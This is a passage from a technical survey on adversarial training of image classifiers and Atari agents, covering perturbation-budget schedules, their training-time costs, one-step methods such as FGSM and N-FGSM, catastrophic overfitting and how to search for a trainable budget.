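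The rising and falling schedules cover the same range, so the large gap between them shows that order matters. Part of the gap is probably because the falling schedule ends with almost clean training, when the network can lose robustness. But the falling schedule's accuracy on unmodified videos was also 13 points lower than the rising schedule's, so it didn't simply trade robustness for clean accuracy.

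The random method draws from budgets between 0 and 12 and favours those at which the network currently has the highest loss. It reached 25.7% at a test budget of 8, better than the fixed budget but 3.5 points below the rising one. These results have no error bars, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

The rising budget did not prevent robust overfitting, in which a network keeps improving on attacked training examples without a matching improvement on new ones. The gap between training and validation accuracy widened throughout the schedule. Kinfu and Vidal attribute this to the stronger attacks, but longer training could also be responsible, because the budget and the amount of training increased together.

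## What a schedule costs in training time

Almost all the extra time in adversarial training goes into attack iterations, so a schedule that raises the perturbation budget saves time only if it also uses fewer iterations or skips the attack in some epochs.

### Counting passes

By the usual estimate, which Shafahi and colleagues also give, a batch with K attack iterations takes about K + 1 passes, including one for the weight update. If K varies between epochs, the cost of the whole run relative to a run at the highest K is:

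$$\frac{\text{cost with the schedule}}{\text{cost at } K_{\max} \text{ throughout}}=\frac{\bar K+1}{K_{\max}+1}$$

K̄ is the average number of attack iterations, K, over all epochs, counting an epoch without an attack as zero. A warm-up that keeps K at 10 throughout has a K̄ of 10, so it saves no training time, however small its early perturbation budgets are.

Three schedules show what savings are realistic:

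- The budget rises from zero to its target over the first half of training, and K rises with it from 0 to 10. The first half averages 6 passes per batch and the second half takes 11, for an overall average of 8.5. The run costs 77% as much as one at a fixed budget.
- The first 12 of 50 epochs use clean images, as in Epsilon-Scheduling, and the other 38 use 7 iterations. The total is 12 × 1 + 38 × 8 = 316 passes per batch position, compared with 400, or 79%.
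- K rises linearly from 2 to 10 over the whole run, as in Amata. The average is 7 passes instead of 11, or 64%.

A warm start can save much more training time when the target budget is large. Shaeiri and colleagues reached 32/255 with 150 epochs of 10 iterations and 5 epochs of 40, which add up to 1,855 passes. Using 40 iterations in all 155 epochs would take 6,355 passes, so the warm start needs 29% as many. For their more successful target of 16/255, they used 20 iterations in the last 5 epochs, and the warm start needs 54% as many passes as using 20 iterations throughout.

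### Why measured slowdowns are smaller

The K + 1 rule predicts that 10-step training takes 11 times as long as ordinary training. Some measurements agree with it, but others fall well short. The last column below divides the extra time per attack iteration by the time for ordinary training:

| Experiment | Iterations | Predicted slowdown | Measured slowdown | Relative cost of one iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
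| Ye and colleagues, ResNet-18 (2020) | 10 | 11 | 11.0 | 1.00 |
| Shafahi and colleagues, WideResNet (2019) | 7 | 8 | 6.9 | 0.85 |
| Gupta and colleagues, WideResNet (2020) | 10 | 11 | 6.7 | 0.57 |
| Gupta and colleagues, ResNet-50 (2020) | 10 | 11 | 6.2 | 0.52 |

The gap probably has two causes. First, a backward pass in ordinary training computes gradients for both the weights and each layer's input. An attack needs only the input gradients, so efficient code can skip roughly a third of the work. Ten iterations would then slow training by a factor of about 7.7. Second, loading and augmenting images, updating the weights and synchronizing several graphics processors take time that doesn't grow with K. These steps add time to ordinary training but not to an attack iteration.

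Later measurements fit a training time made up of a fixed amount plus a constant amount per attack step. *TAET* (2025), a method for datasets in which some classes have few images, took 54, 85, 208 and 270 seconds per epoch with 5, 10, 30 and 40 steps. A fixed 23 seconds plus 6.2 seconds per step matches all four times to within a second. Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, replace the attack on MNIST with a penalty that takes as much computation as 2.8 PGD steps, and report that this reduces training computation by a factor of 8.7 compared with 40 steps. Those two figures are consistent only if the fixed part of training takes about as much computation as two steps.

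If r is the relative cost of one iteration, the ratio for a schedule becomes (1 + rK̄)/(1 + rK_max). The three worked cases change surprisingly little:

| Schedule | r = 1 | r = 0.55 | r = 0.27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| K rises with the budget for half the run | 77% | 79% | 82% |
| 12 of 50 epochs without an attack | 79% | 81% | 84% |
| K rises from 2 to 10 | 64% | 66% | 71% |

The K + 1 rule can therefore overstate the slowdown from adversarial training by more than half and still predict a schedule's relative time saving to within a few percentage points.

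### What Amata saved

Amata, which starts with a few large attack steps and moves to many small ones, is the best test of the formula because Ye and colleagues timed every method on the same hardware. Amata's full CIFAR-10 run took 14,309 seconds, 62% of the 23,108 seconds for 10-step PGD and close to the 64% the formula predicts. The difference may come from rounding, since the number of attack steps, K, has to be a whole number and always rounding it down would give 59%.

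The other timings in the 2020 paper mix two kinds of measurement. Some cover a whole run, while others stop once the network reaches a chosen accuracy:

| Data | Iterations | Amata | Comparison | Share of time | Measured until |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 to 10 | 14,309 s | 23,108 s | 62% | end of training |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 to 10 | 3,045 s | 6,944 s | 44% | robust error below 55% |
| MNIST | 5 to 40 | 698 s | 1,086 s | 64% | end of training |
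| Caltech256 | 10 to 20 | 3,403 s | 4,956 s | 69% | 28% robust accuracy |
| ImageNet | 2 to 4 | 948 min | 1,318 min | 72% | 30% robust accuracy |

According to the abstract, similar or better robustness takes "around 1/3 to 1/2 the computational time", but only one of these five comparisons falls in that range. The time saved ranges from 28% to 56%, so "one-third to one-half" describes the saving better than the time used.

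The 44% result is much better than the full-run figure because Amata's early epochs are its fastest. At the speeds Ye and colleagues report, 10-step PGD completes about 30 epochs in 6,944 seconds. If the same 100-epoch schedule produced both CIFAR-10 results, Amata completed roughly 33 to 37 epochs in 3,045 seconds. So Amata probably needed slightly more epochs to reach the same accuracy, but each took less than half as long. A higher accuracy threshold would have included more of Amata's slower, later epochs and reduced its advantage.

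Some methods use fewer iterations without a preset schedule. Friendly training, which stops each attack soon after it succeeds, took 14,586 seconds in the same comparison, almost the same as Amata, but its robust accuracy was about 6 points lower. Dynamic training, which measures the quality of each attack, took 13% longer than 10-step PGD. The quality checks evidently took more time than stopping early saved.

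*Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* (2025) similarly uses a less precise attack to save computation, then makes it more precise during training by lowering a threshold exponentially. Faster decay makes the attacks more accurate but requires more computation, so the user again has to choose the decay rate.

### Starting without an attack

Epochs on unmodified images take the least computation. Delayed Adversarial Training, by Gupta and colleagues, uses only these epochs until the loss levels off, then switches straight to 10-step PGD at the full budget. After each epoch, the method compares the training loss with its average over the previous W epochs, and it switches when the two are within D% of each other.

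Gupta and colleagues reported these results in 2020. Robust accuracy is under 10-step PGD at 8/255 for the CIFAR datasets, and under 40-step PGD at 0.3 for MNIST:

| Data and network | Hours, full | Hours, delayed | Robust accuracy, full | Robust accuracy, delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 14.7 | 7.8 | 48.5% | 49.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 6.8 | 3.7 | 41.0% | 41.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 37.0% | 40.4% |
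| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 6.9 | 4.0 | 15.2% | 15.2% |
| MNIST, small network | 2.2 | 1.9 | 91.4% | 91.9% |

Delaying the attack saved 14% to 47% of the training time and did not reduce robust accuracy in any of these settings. Clean accuracy rose by up to 2.4 points or fell by up to 1. The WideResNet's timings imply that it switched to adversarial training at around epoch 86 of 155, so more than half of its epochs had no attack. In a run about half as long, the saving on the same network fell to 28%. The 2.5-fold reduction reported in the abstract comes from runs that also stopped early, such as a WideResNet run that took 4.1 hours instead of 10.9.

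These baselines are weak, though. The fixed-budget ResNet-18 that Pang and colleagues trained in the same year scored 8 points higher than the delayed one, even though it was evaluated on a harder test, AutoAttack. The experiments show that a delay does no harm to a mediocre training recipe, but it might lower the score of a better one.

*Ignition Phase* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes a more modest claim for the same idea. It puts a phase of ordinary training before several established adversarial methods and reports time savings of 8 to 25%, with comparable or better robustness. By the pass count, a 25% saving requires at least a quarter of the epochs to be attack-free.

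#### When an abrupt switch works

Delayed training jumps from no attack to the full budget in one epoch, as did the fine-tuning runs that failed in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*. Delayed training probably survives the jump because the network can still change easily. Gupta and colleagues trained from random weights and switched while the learning rate was still at its initial value of 0.1. When they waited until after the first cut in the learning rate, at epoch 100, both clean and robust accuracy suffered. They also warn against training on clean images until convergence before switching.

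A pretrained backbone resembles a network that switched too late, because it has already had a long period of ordinary training and is normally fine-tuned with small learning rates to preserve what it has learned. But the two experiments also differ in architecture, dataset and training length, so the learning rate may not be the whole explanation. An abrupt switch seems reasonable when training from scratch with a high learning rate, while a pretrained network needs a gradual rise in the perturbation budget.

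### The cheaper rival: one-step training

Schedules reduce the average number of attack iterations from 10 to perhaps 6 or 7. One-step methods reduce it to 1, or reuse the gradients computed for the weight updates.

Free training, the method of Shafahi and colleagues, trains on the same batch m times in a row. Each backward pass gives gradients for both the weights and the image, so the method updates the weights and the perturbation together, and the perturbation grows stronger with each repeat. Dividing the number of epochs by m keeps the total number of passes the same as in ordinary training. In 2019, a WideResNet trained this way on CIFAR-10 with m = 8 took 785 minutes, compared with 780 for ordinary training and 5,418 for 7-step PGD training. Its accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack was 46.82%, slightly above the 45.84% of the network trained with 7-step PGD.

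Free training still requires choosing m. With m = 2, robust accuracy was only 33.92%, and raising m to 10 lowered clean accuracy by 2 points without improving robustness. Gupta and colleagues object that finding a good m may take several runs, which would offset part of the time saved.

*Fast is better than free* (2020) returns to FGSM and adds a random start and a learning rate that rises and then falls. Each batch needs two passes, so by the formula training should take 18% as long as with 10-step PGD. *Overfitting or Underfitting?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reports measurements of 15% on a ResNet-18 and 18% on a WideResNet.

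*Make Some Noise* (de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, 2022) introduced N-FGSM, which adds stronger noise before the gradient step and does not clip the result back to the budget. N-FGSM matched or beat the robustness of GradAlign and trained three times as fast. GradAlign is an earlier method that penalizes changes in the gradient's direction between nearby points.

#### A comparison under one recipe

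Comparing published times is unreliable because researchers use different networks, hardware and training lengths. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, avoid this by training more than 20 methods with one codebase and one recipe. These are some of their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, averaged over three runs with standard deviations:

| Training | Time | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
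| PGD | 6,954 s | 44.33 ± 0.08% |
| PGD with weight averaging | 7,027 s | 50.49 ± 0.15% |
| Free | 1,979 s | 44.34 ± 0.17% |
| FGSM with a random start | 1,902 s | 43.09 ± 5.33% |
| N-FGSM | 1,941 s | 47.77 ± 0.41% |
| LIET | 2,605 s | 49.99 ± 0.15% |
| GradAlign | 5,612 s | 47.99 ± 0.62% |

PGD with weight averaging is the fairer baseline. Weight averaging keeps a running average of the network's weights and tests that average instead of the latest weights. Pan and Yao say they applied it to every method, but their results list PGD both with and without it. One-step training, which is popularly thought to beat PGD, easily beats the plain version but narrowly fails to beat the version with weight averaging.

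LIET, which keeps label information out of the attack, still took 37% as long to train as PGD with weight averaging, and its robust accuracy was half a percentage point lower. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, it took 40% as long and scored 19.88%, against 19.77% for PGD. None of the three worked schedules saves nearly as much time.

Schedules also save little training time with a one-step method. The single iteration can't be cut without removing the attack, and a clean epoch saves only one of two passes. Making 12 of 50 epochs clean would save 12% of the time, compared with 21% with a multi-step attack.

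### The risk of catastrophic overfitting

One-step training saves this time but risks catastrophic overfitting. Li and colleagues saw the robust accuracy of a network trained with FGSM fall from 44.36% to 0% in a single epoch. The attack's perturbations had become no more harmful than random noise, so from then on the network was effectively training on clean images.

Gui, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm*, examined a run that collapsed at epoch 91. After the collapse, for most of the images that the network misclassified without an attack, the FGSM perturbation lowered the loss by pushing the network towards the correct answer.

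Catastrophic overfitting doesn't show up in ordinary training logs. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), Pan saved a network's weights every 100 batches during a collapse. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Pan then evaluated the network along a straight line from a running average of its weights to the collapsed weights. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along the way, so it gave gradient descent almost no signal to reverse the drift, even though robust accuracy fell by about 70 to 77%.

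The protection that takes the least training time is to test for a collapse and stop training if one occurs. *Fast is better than free* runs a 5-step PGD attack on a single batch at the end of each epoch, which takes almost no time. But the attack must be strong enough to detect the collapse. In Pan's experiment, accuracy against a 3-step attack rose to 86% during the collapse.

Pan's remedy resets the weights to their running average when robust accuracy on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best value. Together with a new one-step training loss, this reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack in 1.05 hours, compared with about 2 hours for PGD. Two of four runs collapsed without the reset, and none did with it. Pan acknowledges that four runs are too few to rule out a substantial failure rate. The choice of threshold also matters, since one run finished at 50.61% with a threshold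 of 8 points but at 7.94% with 10.

*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) proposes a faster method, which adapts the norm used in the one-step attack. The method avoided a collapse in every configuration tested at 8/255 and took only 2% longer than plain FGSM training.

#### Would a rising budget prevent the collapse?

With a larger budget, robustness is more likely to collapse during training, and it collapses earlier. *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2023) trained a WideResNet with plain FGSM, and robustness collapsed at epoch 15 with a budget of 8/255 and at epoch 4 with 16/255. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) found that a random start does not prevent the collapse at larger budgets. According to *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022), larger steps also raise the risk,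 particularly for images with large gradients.

This suggests that raising the budget gradually would postpone the collapse, since the network would spend its first epochs at budgets where FGSM is fairly safe. Zhao and colleagues found a link between collapses and large budgets on low-confidence images, which also supports this, since a new network has low confidence on nearly every image.

But a warm-up can postpone a collapse without preventing it, because the rest of the run uses the full budget and the risk returns. The collapses in Li and colleagues' experiment (epoch 21) and Gui and colleagues' (epoch 91) came long after the networks had learned to classify images.

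Changing the budget every epoch might also help by giving networks no fixed perturbation size to adapt to, though only while the budget keeps changing. *SORA* tested collapsed networks against FGSM at many budgets and found that their accuracy peaked at a particular perturbation size, which grew with the training budget. The networks had adapted to perturbations of roughly one size.

None of these experiments raised the budget over time, so the idea remains untested. A direct test would train the same network with FGSM many times, both at a fixed budget of 16/255 and with a warm-up to 16/255, and compare how often and when training collapses. Until someone does this, a budget schedule is not a substitute for a method such as N-FGSM or for regular checks with a multi-step attack.

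### What counts as a saving

A claim that a method is faster can refer to the time per epoch, the time to reach a given accuracy, or the total time including the runs needed to choose its settings. The speedup can differ greatly between these measures.

Time per epoch is the easiest part of training time to predict, but published estimates can still be wrong. *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (2025) attacks only a selected fraction of each batch. On CIFAR-10, this cut training time by 22%, from 255.6 minutes to 198.5, which the paper describes as "nearly a 2× reduction". Its formula assumes that attacking a fraction ρ of the images multiplies the total time by ρ, which leaves out the training pass and all other fixed work.

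Time to a given accuracy matters more in practice, and it can make a schedule look better or worse. When a fixed budget fails, as it did for Swin on the Aircraft dataset, time per epoch hardly matters. But when a fixed budget works well, a schedule that spends many epochs on weak attacks may need extra epochs to catch up. The comparison also depends on the accuracy chosen, as with Amata's 44% and 62% on the same dataset.

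Tuning can cancel the saving altogether. Suppose that a schedule cuts the cost of a run to a share s of the original, and that choosing its length and shape takes j full trial runs. If the practitioner then trains n final networks with those settings, the schedule saves time overall only if:

$$s\,(n+j)<n\qquad\text{or}\qquad n>\frac{s}{1-s}\,j$$

With the first worked schedule (s = 0.77), it takes more than three final runs to save as much time as one trial run uses. With Amata's CIFAR-10 schedule (s = 0.62), it takes between one and two. N-FGSM takes 28% as long as PGD with weight averaging, so a practitioner could make two trial runs and one final run in less time than a single PGD run.

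Gupta and colleagues say their method avoids time-consuming tuning, but they also report tuning W and D empirically and don't count the time this took. Smaller networks or shorter runs can reduce the time spent on trials, as long as the best values carry over to the full run. Reusing the same values across many runs saves more. Epsilon-Scheduling kept its two hinge epochs in all 30 settings, so even several trial runs would have added little time per setting. Someone training a single network at a commonly used budget can't spread out the tuning time this way, and would save more time with a one-step method or by copying a published schedule unchanged.

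## Whether a schedule can find a suitable budget

A rising schedule passes through every budget below its target. If training works up to some budget and then breaks down, a single run could in principle find the right target, with no need to train a separate network at each candidate budget. This depends on how "suitable" is defined and on how reliably one can tell from a run that the budget has become too large.

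Most of the methods covered so far leave the choice of budget to the user. The automatic version of Epsilon-Scheduling determines when the budget starts to rise but not its final value, and MMA training searches for each image's boundary only up to a cap that the user sets.

### Three meanings of "suitable"

A suitable budget can mean any of these limits:

- The trainable limit is the largest budget at which training succeeds. It depends on the network, the training method and the definition of success.
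- The affordable limit is the largest budget whose loss of clean accuracy is acceptable. It depends on the application as well.
- The label limit is the largest budget that leaves the true label unchanged. It depends only on the images and on how people see them.

With a warm-up to 24/255, the CIFAR-10 network of Ding and colleagues classified 58% of unmodified images correctly but did no better than chance against attacks at 24/255. Training therefore succeeded only if the goal was to learn the task, rather than to be robust at the target budget.

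The affordable limit varies with the training method. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, trained CIFAR-10 networks with four methods at two fixed budgets. One of the methods, AWP, also trains against harmful shifts in the network's weights. Robust accuracy here is under GAMA, a 100-step gradient attack:

| Method | Clean, trained at 8/255 | Clean, trained at 16/255 | Robust at 16/255, trained at 8/255 | Robust at 16/255, trained at 16/255 |
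|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 81.12% | 64.93% | 15.77% | 26.73% |
| Friendly | 84.36% | 75.27% | 15.18% | 22.93% |
| TRADES | 80.53% | 75.30% | 19.27% | 10.10% |
| AWP | 80.47% | 71.63% | 19.66% | 15.92% |

Someone willing to give up 10 points of clean accuracy could train at 16/255 with every method except PGD. But for TRADES and AWP, doing so also lowered robustness at 16/255, so a search based only on clean accuracy would pick a budget that made both measures worse.

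The label limit is the hardest to find from a training run, because training loss and accuracy are both measured against the original label, even if it no longer fits the image. Addepalli and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 frog that starts to look like a deer after an attack within 16/255, while ordinary adversarial training still uses the label "frog". They consider perturbations of 8/255 imperceptible and find that those of 32/255 often change what the image shows. The human study by Bartoldson and colleagues suggests that even 8/255 is too large for some images.

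The largest budget that preserves an image's label also differs between images. In examples from Addepalli and colleagues, low-contrast images change class at smaller budgets than high-contrast ones. A single budget for the whole dataset must therefore be small enough for the images that change class most easily, or some labels will be wrong.

### Training beyond the label limit

Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training, the method that Addepalli and colleagues propose, trains at budgets where some labels change. ("Oracle" is their word for a person's judgement of what an image shows.) The budget in epoch t of T is:

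$$\varepsilon(t)=\max\left(\frac{\varepsilon_{\max}}{4},\;\varepsilon_{\max}\frac{t}{T}\right)$$

When the maximum perturbation budget is 16/255 and training lasts 110 epochs, the budget stays at 4/255 for about the first 27 epochs, reaches 12/255 around epoch 83 and reaches 16/255 only in the last epoch. The attack takes 5 iterations during this flat phase and 10 afterwards. According to Addepalli and colleagues, the flat phase builds robustness faster and the later rise keeps training stable.

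For perturbation budgets up to 12/255, the method trains the network to give similar outputs for the attacked image and the original. Above that, it alternates between two kinds of training step.

One kind allows the network to change its answer. It runs PGD at a reference budget at least as large as the maximum, where attacks on a robust network tend to resemble another class. It then shrinks the perturbation to the current budget and trains the network towards a mixture of two predictions:

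$$\text{target}=\alpha\, f(x)+(1-\alpha)\, f(x+\delta_{\text{ref}})$$

f(x) is the network's prediction for the original image, and the other prediction is for the image under the reference attack. Suppose α is 0.8, and the network gives "frog" a probability of 90% on the original and 30% under the reference attack. The target for "frog" is 78%, so the network can become somewhat less certain as the image becomes more ambiguous.

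The other kind of step requires the model's prediction to stay the same, so it needs perturbations that don't change what the image shows. The attack raises the classification loss while limiting LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look to people.

These are the 2022 results on CIFAR-10. The last column combines two attacks that don't use gradients. Addepalli and colleagues prefer these at 16/255 because gradient attacks on robust networks are more likely to change the true label:

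| Network and method | Clean | AutoAttack, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 | Gradient-free, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, AWP | 80.47% | 49.87% | 19.23% | 27.20% |
| ResNet-18, oracle-aligned | 80.24% | 50.88% | 22.05% | 29.56% |
| WideResNet-34-10, AWP | 85.36% | 56.17% | 23.11% | 30.87% |
| WideResNet-34-10, oracle-aligned | 85.32% | 58.04% | 26.57% | 35.31% |

The method improved robustness at both budgets with almost no loss of clean accuracy, and training took about as long as with AWP. The best model in Bunzel's 2026 comparison has since reached 75.28% at 8/255.

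The special treatment of labels explains only part of the improvement. When Addepalli and colleagues removed both the mixed targets and the LPIPS term, ResNet-18 lost 3 points of clean accuracy, but its GAMA accuracy at 16/255 rose from 22.73% to 24.93%, 9 points above AWP at a fixed 16/255. The remaining differences from AWP include the rising budget, a different attack loss and a doubled image perturbation in the step that shifts the weights, and the main ablations don't separate the schedule's effect from the others.

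The method doesn't find the label limit either. Addepalli and colleagues call the maximum budget a "system specification", and they judged by eye which budgets were imperceptible.

### Raising the budget until training breaks down

Shaeiri and colleagues propose a way to find the trainable limit. On MNIST, their iterative adversarial training starts the budget at zero and raises it by 0.01 per epoch. The user plots the training loss under attack and stops when the loss jumps.

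In 2020, a network trained with a budget that rose gradually to 0.4 reached 98% clean accuracy, 95% robust accuracy at 0.3 and 91% at 0.4. These results are within one percentage point of those from a warm start using a network trained at 0.3. Training length was also similar, at 40 epochs for the gradual rise and 35 for the warm start.

The stopping rule assumes that a normal rise in the loss looks different from a breakdown. Some rise is inevitable because a larger budget gives the attacker more options. Shaeiri and colleagues look for a "significant sudden increase" but give no numerical threshold, so two people could stop the same run at different budgets.

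The gradual schedules failed on CIFAR-10, where some networks had poor robust accuracy and others overfitted. A rule based only on the training loss can't detect overfitting, since the loss can keep falling while robustness on new images gets worse. Robust accuracy on held-out images would be a safer signal, although measuring it requires an extra attack after each epoch.

The related warm start also looked less useful in later tests. Addepalli and colleagues tuned each method to keep clean accuracy near 80%. Under the gradient-free attacks at 16/255, PGD training then scored 25.13% with a warm start and 25.43% without one.

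### Training several times at each budget

In a single rising run, one bad stage can spoil every later one. Wu and Vorobeychik (2022), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum*, address this by training several times at each budget. Their agents play Atari games while an attacker alters the images on the screen. The method works as follows:

1. Start with an agent that already resists a small budget, and list larger budgets in steps of 1/255.
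2. Train up to K agents at the next budget, each starting from the best agent so far.
3. Score them by their rewards with and without attacks, and keep the best.
4. Test that agent at larger budgets, skip the ones it already resists, and return to step 2.

K was 5 in BankHeist and 3 in the other games.

Repeating the run at each budget could make a schedule much more likely to finish. Suppose each run has an independent 80% chance of success, and a failed stage makes all later stages fail. With one run per budget, the chance of completing all 22 budgets from 4/255 to 25/255 is 0.8²², or about 0.7%. With three runs per budget, at least one succeeds 99.2% of the time at each stage, and the chance of completing all 22 rises to about 84%.

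The 2022 results show a similar contrast. Each cell gives the reward under the strongest of four attacks, followed by the number of training runs. Rewards come from the median of three repetitions:

| Game and test budget | One run per budget | K runs, no skipping | Up to K runs, with skipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, 25/255 | −21.0 / 25 | 21.0 / 66 | 20.9 / 19 |
| Freeway, 20/255 | 0.0 / 20 | 17.4 / 51 | 20.8 / 24 |
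| BankHeist, 15/255 | 0.0 / 15 | 250.5 / 60 | 586.5 / 42 |
| RoadRunner, 15/255 | 0 / 15 | 6,335 / 36 | 1,195 / 20 |

In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, the agents trained with repeated runs played almost perfectly under attacks that made the single-run agent lose every point. The version with skipping used fewer runs than the single-run curriculum, so extra computation doesn't explain its advantage.

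However, the single-run curriculum started with an ordinary agent, while the other two started with one that already resisted attacks up to 3/255. Shaeiri and colleagues found that ordinary weights are a poor starting point for training at large budgets, so the difference in starting agents may explain part of the gap.

Each run took about 12 hours on one graphics processor, so the Pong search took about 33 days of processor time without skipping and 10 days with it. Skipping cut training time by more than half for the four games combined, but by Wu and Vorobeychik's counts it saved only 30% of the runs in BankHeist and 44% in RoadRunner. Their conclusion that it cut training time by more than half in all environments is therefore wrong for those two games.

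Skipping works best when robustness at one budget carries over to much larger ones. In Jumper, a game with computer-generated levels, four training runs were enough to raise the budget from 1/255 to 40/255.

Wu and Vorobeychik used preset target budgets in these experiments, but they suggest setting the target very high and stopping when performance drops noticeably. The method could then be used to find the largest budget at which the agent can still be trained. They also set a minimum reward without attacks, so the same search could look for the largest budget that still meets this minimum. Later reinforcement-learning work, including the 2026 method of Andam and colleagues, still raises the budget during training.

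### What a search costs

The following comparison is an illustration, not a measurement. Suppose there are 16 candidate budgets, from 1/255 to 16/255, and a full training run takes 100 epochs:

| Search | Training needed | Epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Full grid | 16 runs of 100 epochs | 1,600 |
| Bisection | at most 5 runs of 100 epochs | 500 |
| Progressive run | 16 stages of 10 epochs, then one run of 100 | 260 |

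Bisection tests a budget near the middle of the remaining range and discards the half that can't contain the limit. If the limit is 11/255, it might test 8/255 (success), 12/255 (failure), 10/255 (success) and 11/255 (success). It needs up to five runs because there are 17 possible answers, including failure at every budget.

Bisection can miss a suitable budget if a single run fails by chance. After a failure at 8/255, for example, the search never tests budgets above 7/255. Running every test three times would reduce that risk, but five tests would then take 1,500 epochs, almost as many as the full grid.

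The progressive run needs the fewest epochs, and even fewer if training breaks down early. If it fails at 12/255, the search takes 120 epochs and the confirming run another 100. The practitioner has to save the weights after each stage, since the failed stage may have damaged them.

However, the confirming run can show that 11/255 works, but it can't rule out that 12/255 would also work with more training. Checking the next budget takes another 100 epochs and raises the maximum total to 360 epochs, which is still fewer than bisection needs in its worst case.

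### What a guarantee would need

A progressive run is guaranteed to find the trainable limit only if training that works at one budget also works at every smaller one. Chance can break this pattern. Wu and Vorobeychik trained three Pong agents with identical settings at a fixed budget of 25/255, and the agents scored 9.9, −16.9 and 18.0 against attacks at 10/255. Three agents trained at 10/255 all scored −16.7 or lower against the same attacks. A search that used these scores to choose a training budget could therefore reject 10/255 and accept 25/255.

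Each increase would also have to be small enough for the network to adapt, and how small depends on the network's weights. Shaeiri and colleagues raised the budget of a robust network directly from 8/255 to 16/255, whereas fine-tuning failed for Ngnawé and colleagues when the budget jumped from zero to 4/255.

Each stage would also need enough epochs. In the fine-tuning experiments on Aircraft, accuracy at a fixed budget stayed near zero for more than 30 epochs before it began to rise. A progressive run with 10-epoch stages would have ruled out that budget. Longer stages reduce this risk but take more compute and give the model more opportunity to overfit.

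Existing experiments show that the largest budget at which a network can learn depends on the whole training procedure, which is another obstacle to finding a suitable budget with a schedule. Ding and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network learned nothing at a fixed 24/255 but did learn with a warm-up to 24/255. If success means learning the task, a grid of fixed-budget runs would therefore give a smaller maximum budget than a rising schedule for the same network. A budget found with a schedule should be used with that schedule.

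Finally, the attack would have to be strong enough at every budget to reveal a failure.

### When a weak attack hides the limit

The clearest example of a hidden failure is the MNIST network that Shaeiri and colleagues trained up to a budget of 0.5, where no classifier can have robust accuracy above chance. It appeared to have 80% robust accuracy, but this fell sharply under stronger attacks.

The training loss was misleading in the same way. If the attacker can make all images identical, the network has to give them all the same output. With ten equally common classes, the average worst-case loss then can't be lower than log 10, or about 2.3. The measured training loss was only 0.6, so the attack was much weaker than the strongest possible one.

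Shaeiri and colleagues then trained the network against a more precise attack, with 200 steps of size 0.005. The training loss rose to 1.2, and robust accuracy under that attack fell to 30%. They believe an accurate enough attack would make training at 0.5 impossible. The more precise attack was still too weak, since a loss of 1.2 is well below 2.3.

Many standard checks had missed the problem. The original network still looked robust after ten random restarts, after 2,000 attack steps of the original size, and after 100 million random perturbations per image. Smaller attack steps and full gradients exposed it. One-step attacks can also be misleading at smaller budgets. Training with FGSM at 0.4 from random weights appeared to work, but the network had only learned to make its gradients useless to the attacker.

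A budget too large for any model to withstand is therefore a good test of a stopping rule. If a search continues past 0.5 on MNIST or about 128/255 on CIFAR-10, the attack is too weak and the limit the search finds is unreliable. Passing this test doesn't prove that the attack is strong enough at smaller budgets.

Wu and Vorobeychik found the same problem in reinforcement learning. One RoadRunner agent kept its full reward of 45,320 under 30-step PGD at 15/255. Its reward fell to 4,505 when they tried a one-step attack from 1,000 random starts and kept the most harmful result. A budget search that relied on PGD would have accepted this agent and moved on to a larger budget.

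In another game, FruitBot, they stop the search when the one-step training attack no longer lowers the reward but PGD still does. Training past that point would use harmless perturbations, and they found that it reduced robustness. Checking progress with a different attack is a sensible safeguard for any progressive search.

### What is possible with perfect knowledge

Some budgets are too large for any classifier. Shaeiri and colleagues work out which ones are for two simple kinds of data, assuming that the designer knows the exact distribution.

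In the first, each of two equally likely classes forms a round Gaussian cloud. If the centres are a distance D apart and both clouds have standard deviation σ, the lowest possible error under an ℓ2 budget of ε is:

$$\text{error}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{2\varepsilon-D}{2\sigma}\right)$$

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With D = 4 and σ = 1, the error is 2.3% without an attack, 15.9% at a budget of 1 and 50% at a budget of 2. Robustness therefore declines gradually as the budget grows, and the classifier does no better than chance once the budget reaches half the distance between the centres.

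In the second, every input value is either 0 or 1, and each class has its own typical pattern with random errors. Under an ℓ∞ budget below 0.5, a classifier can round each value to recover the original input, so the attack has no effect. At 0.5 the attacker can set every value to 0.5, and the error jumps to 50%.

MNIST is closer to binary data because most of its pixels are nearly black or white, which may be why networks can learn at a budget as large as 0.4. CIFAR-10 pixels take many intermediate values, so rounding to black or white would destroy useful information. The binary model therefore provides little evidence about the limit for CIFAR-10.

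Shaeiri and colleagues prove that finding the most robust classifier is NP-hard in general, even with perfect knowledge of the data, which means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. They turn a graph into a classification task in which each vertex becomes a data point with its own label. If an edge joins two vertices, an attack can turn one point into the other. The most robust classifier then gives the largest set of vertices that are all at least three edges apart, and finding such a set is a known NP-hard problem.

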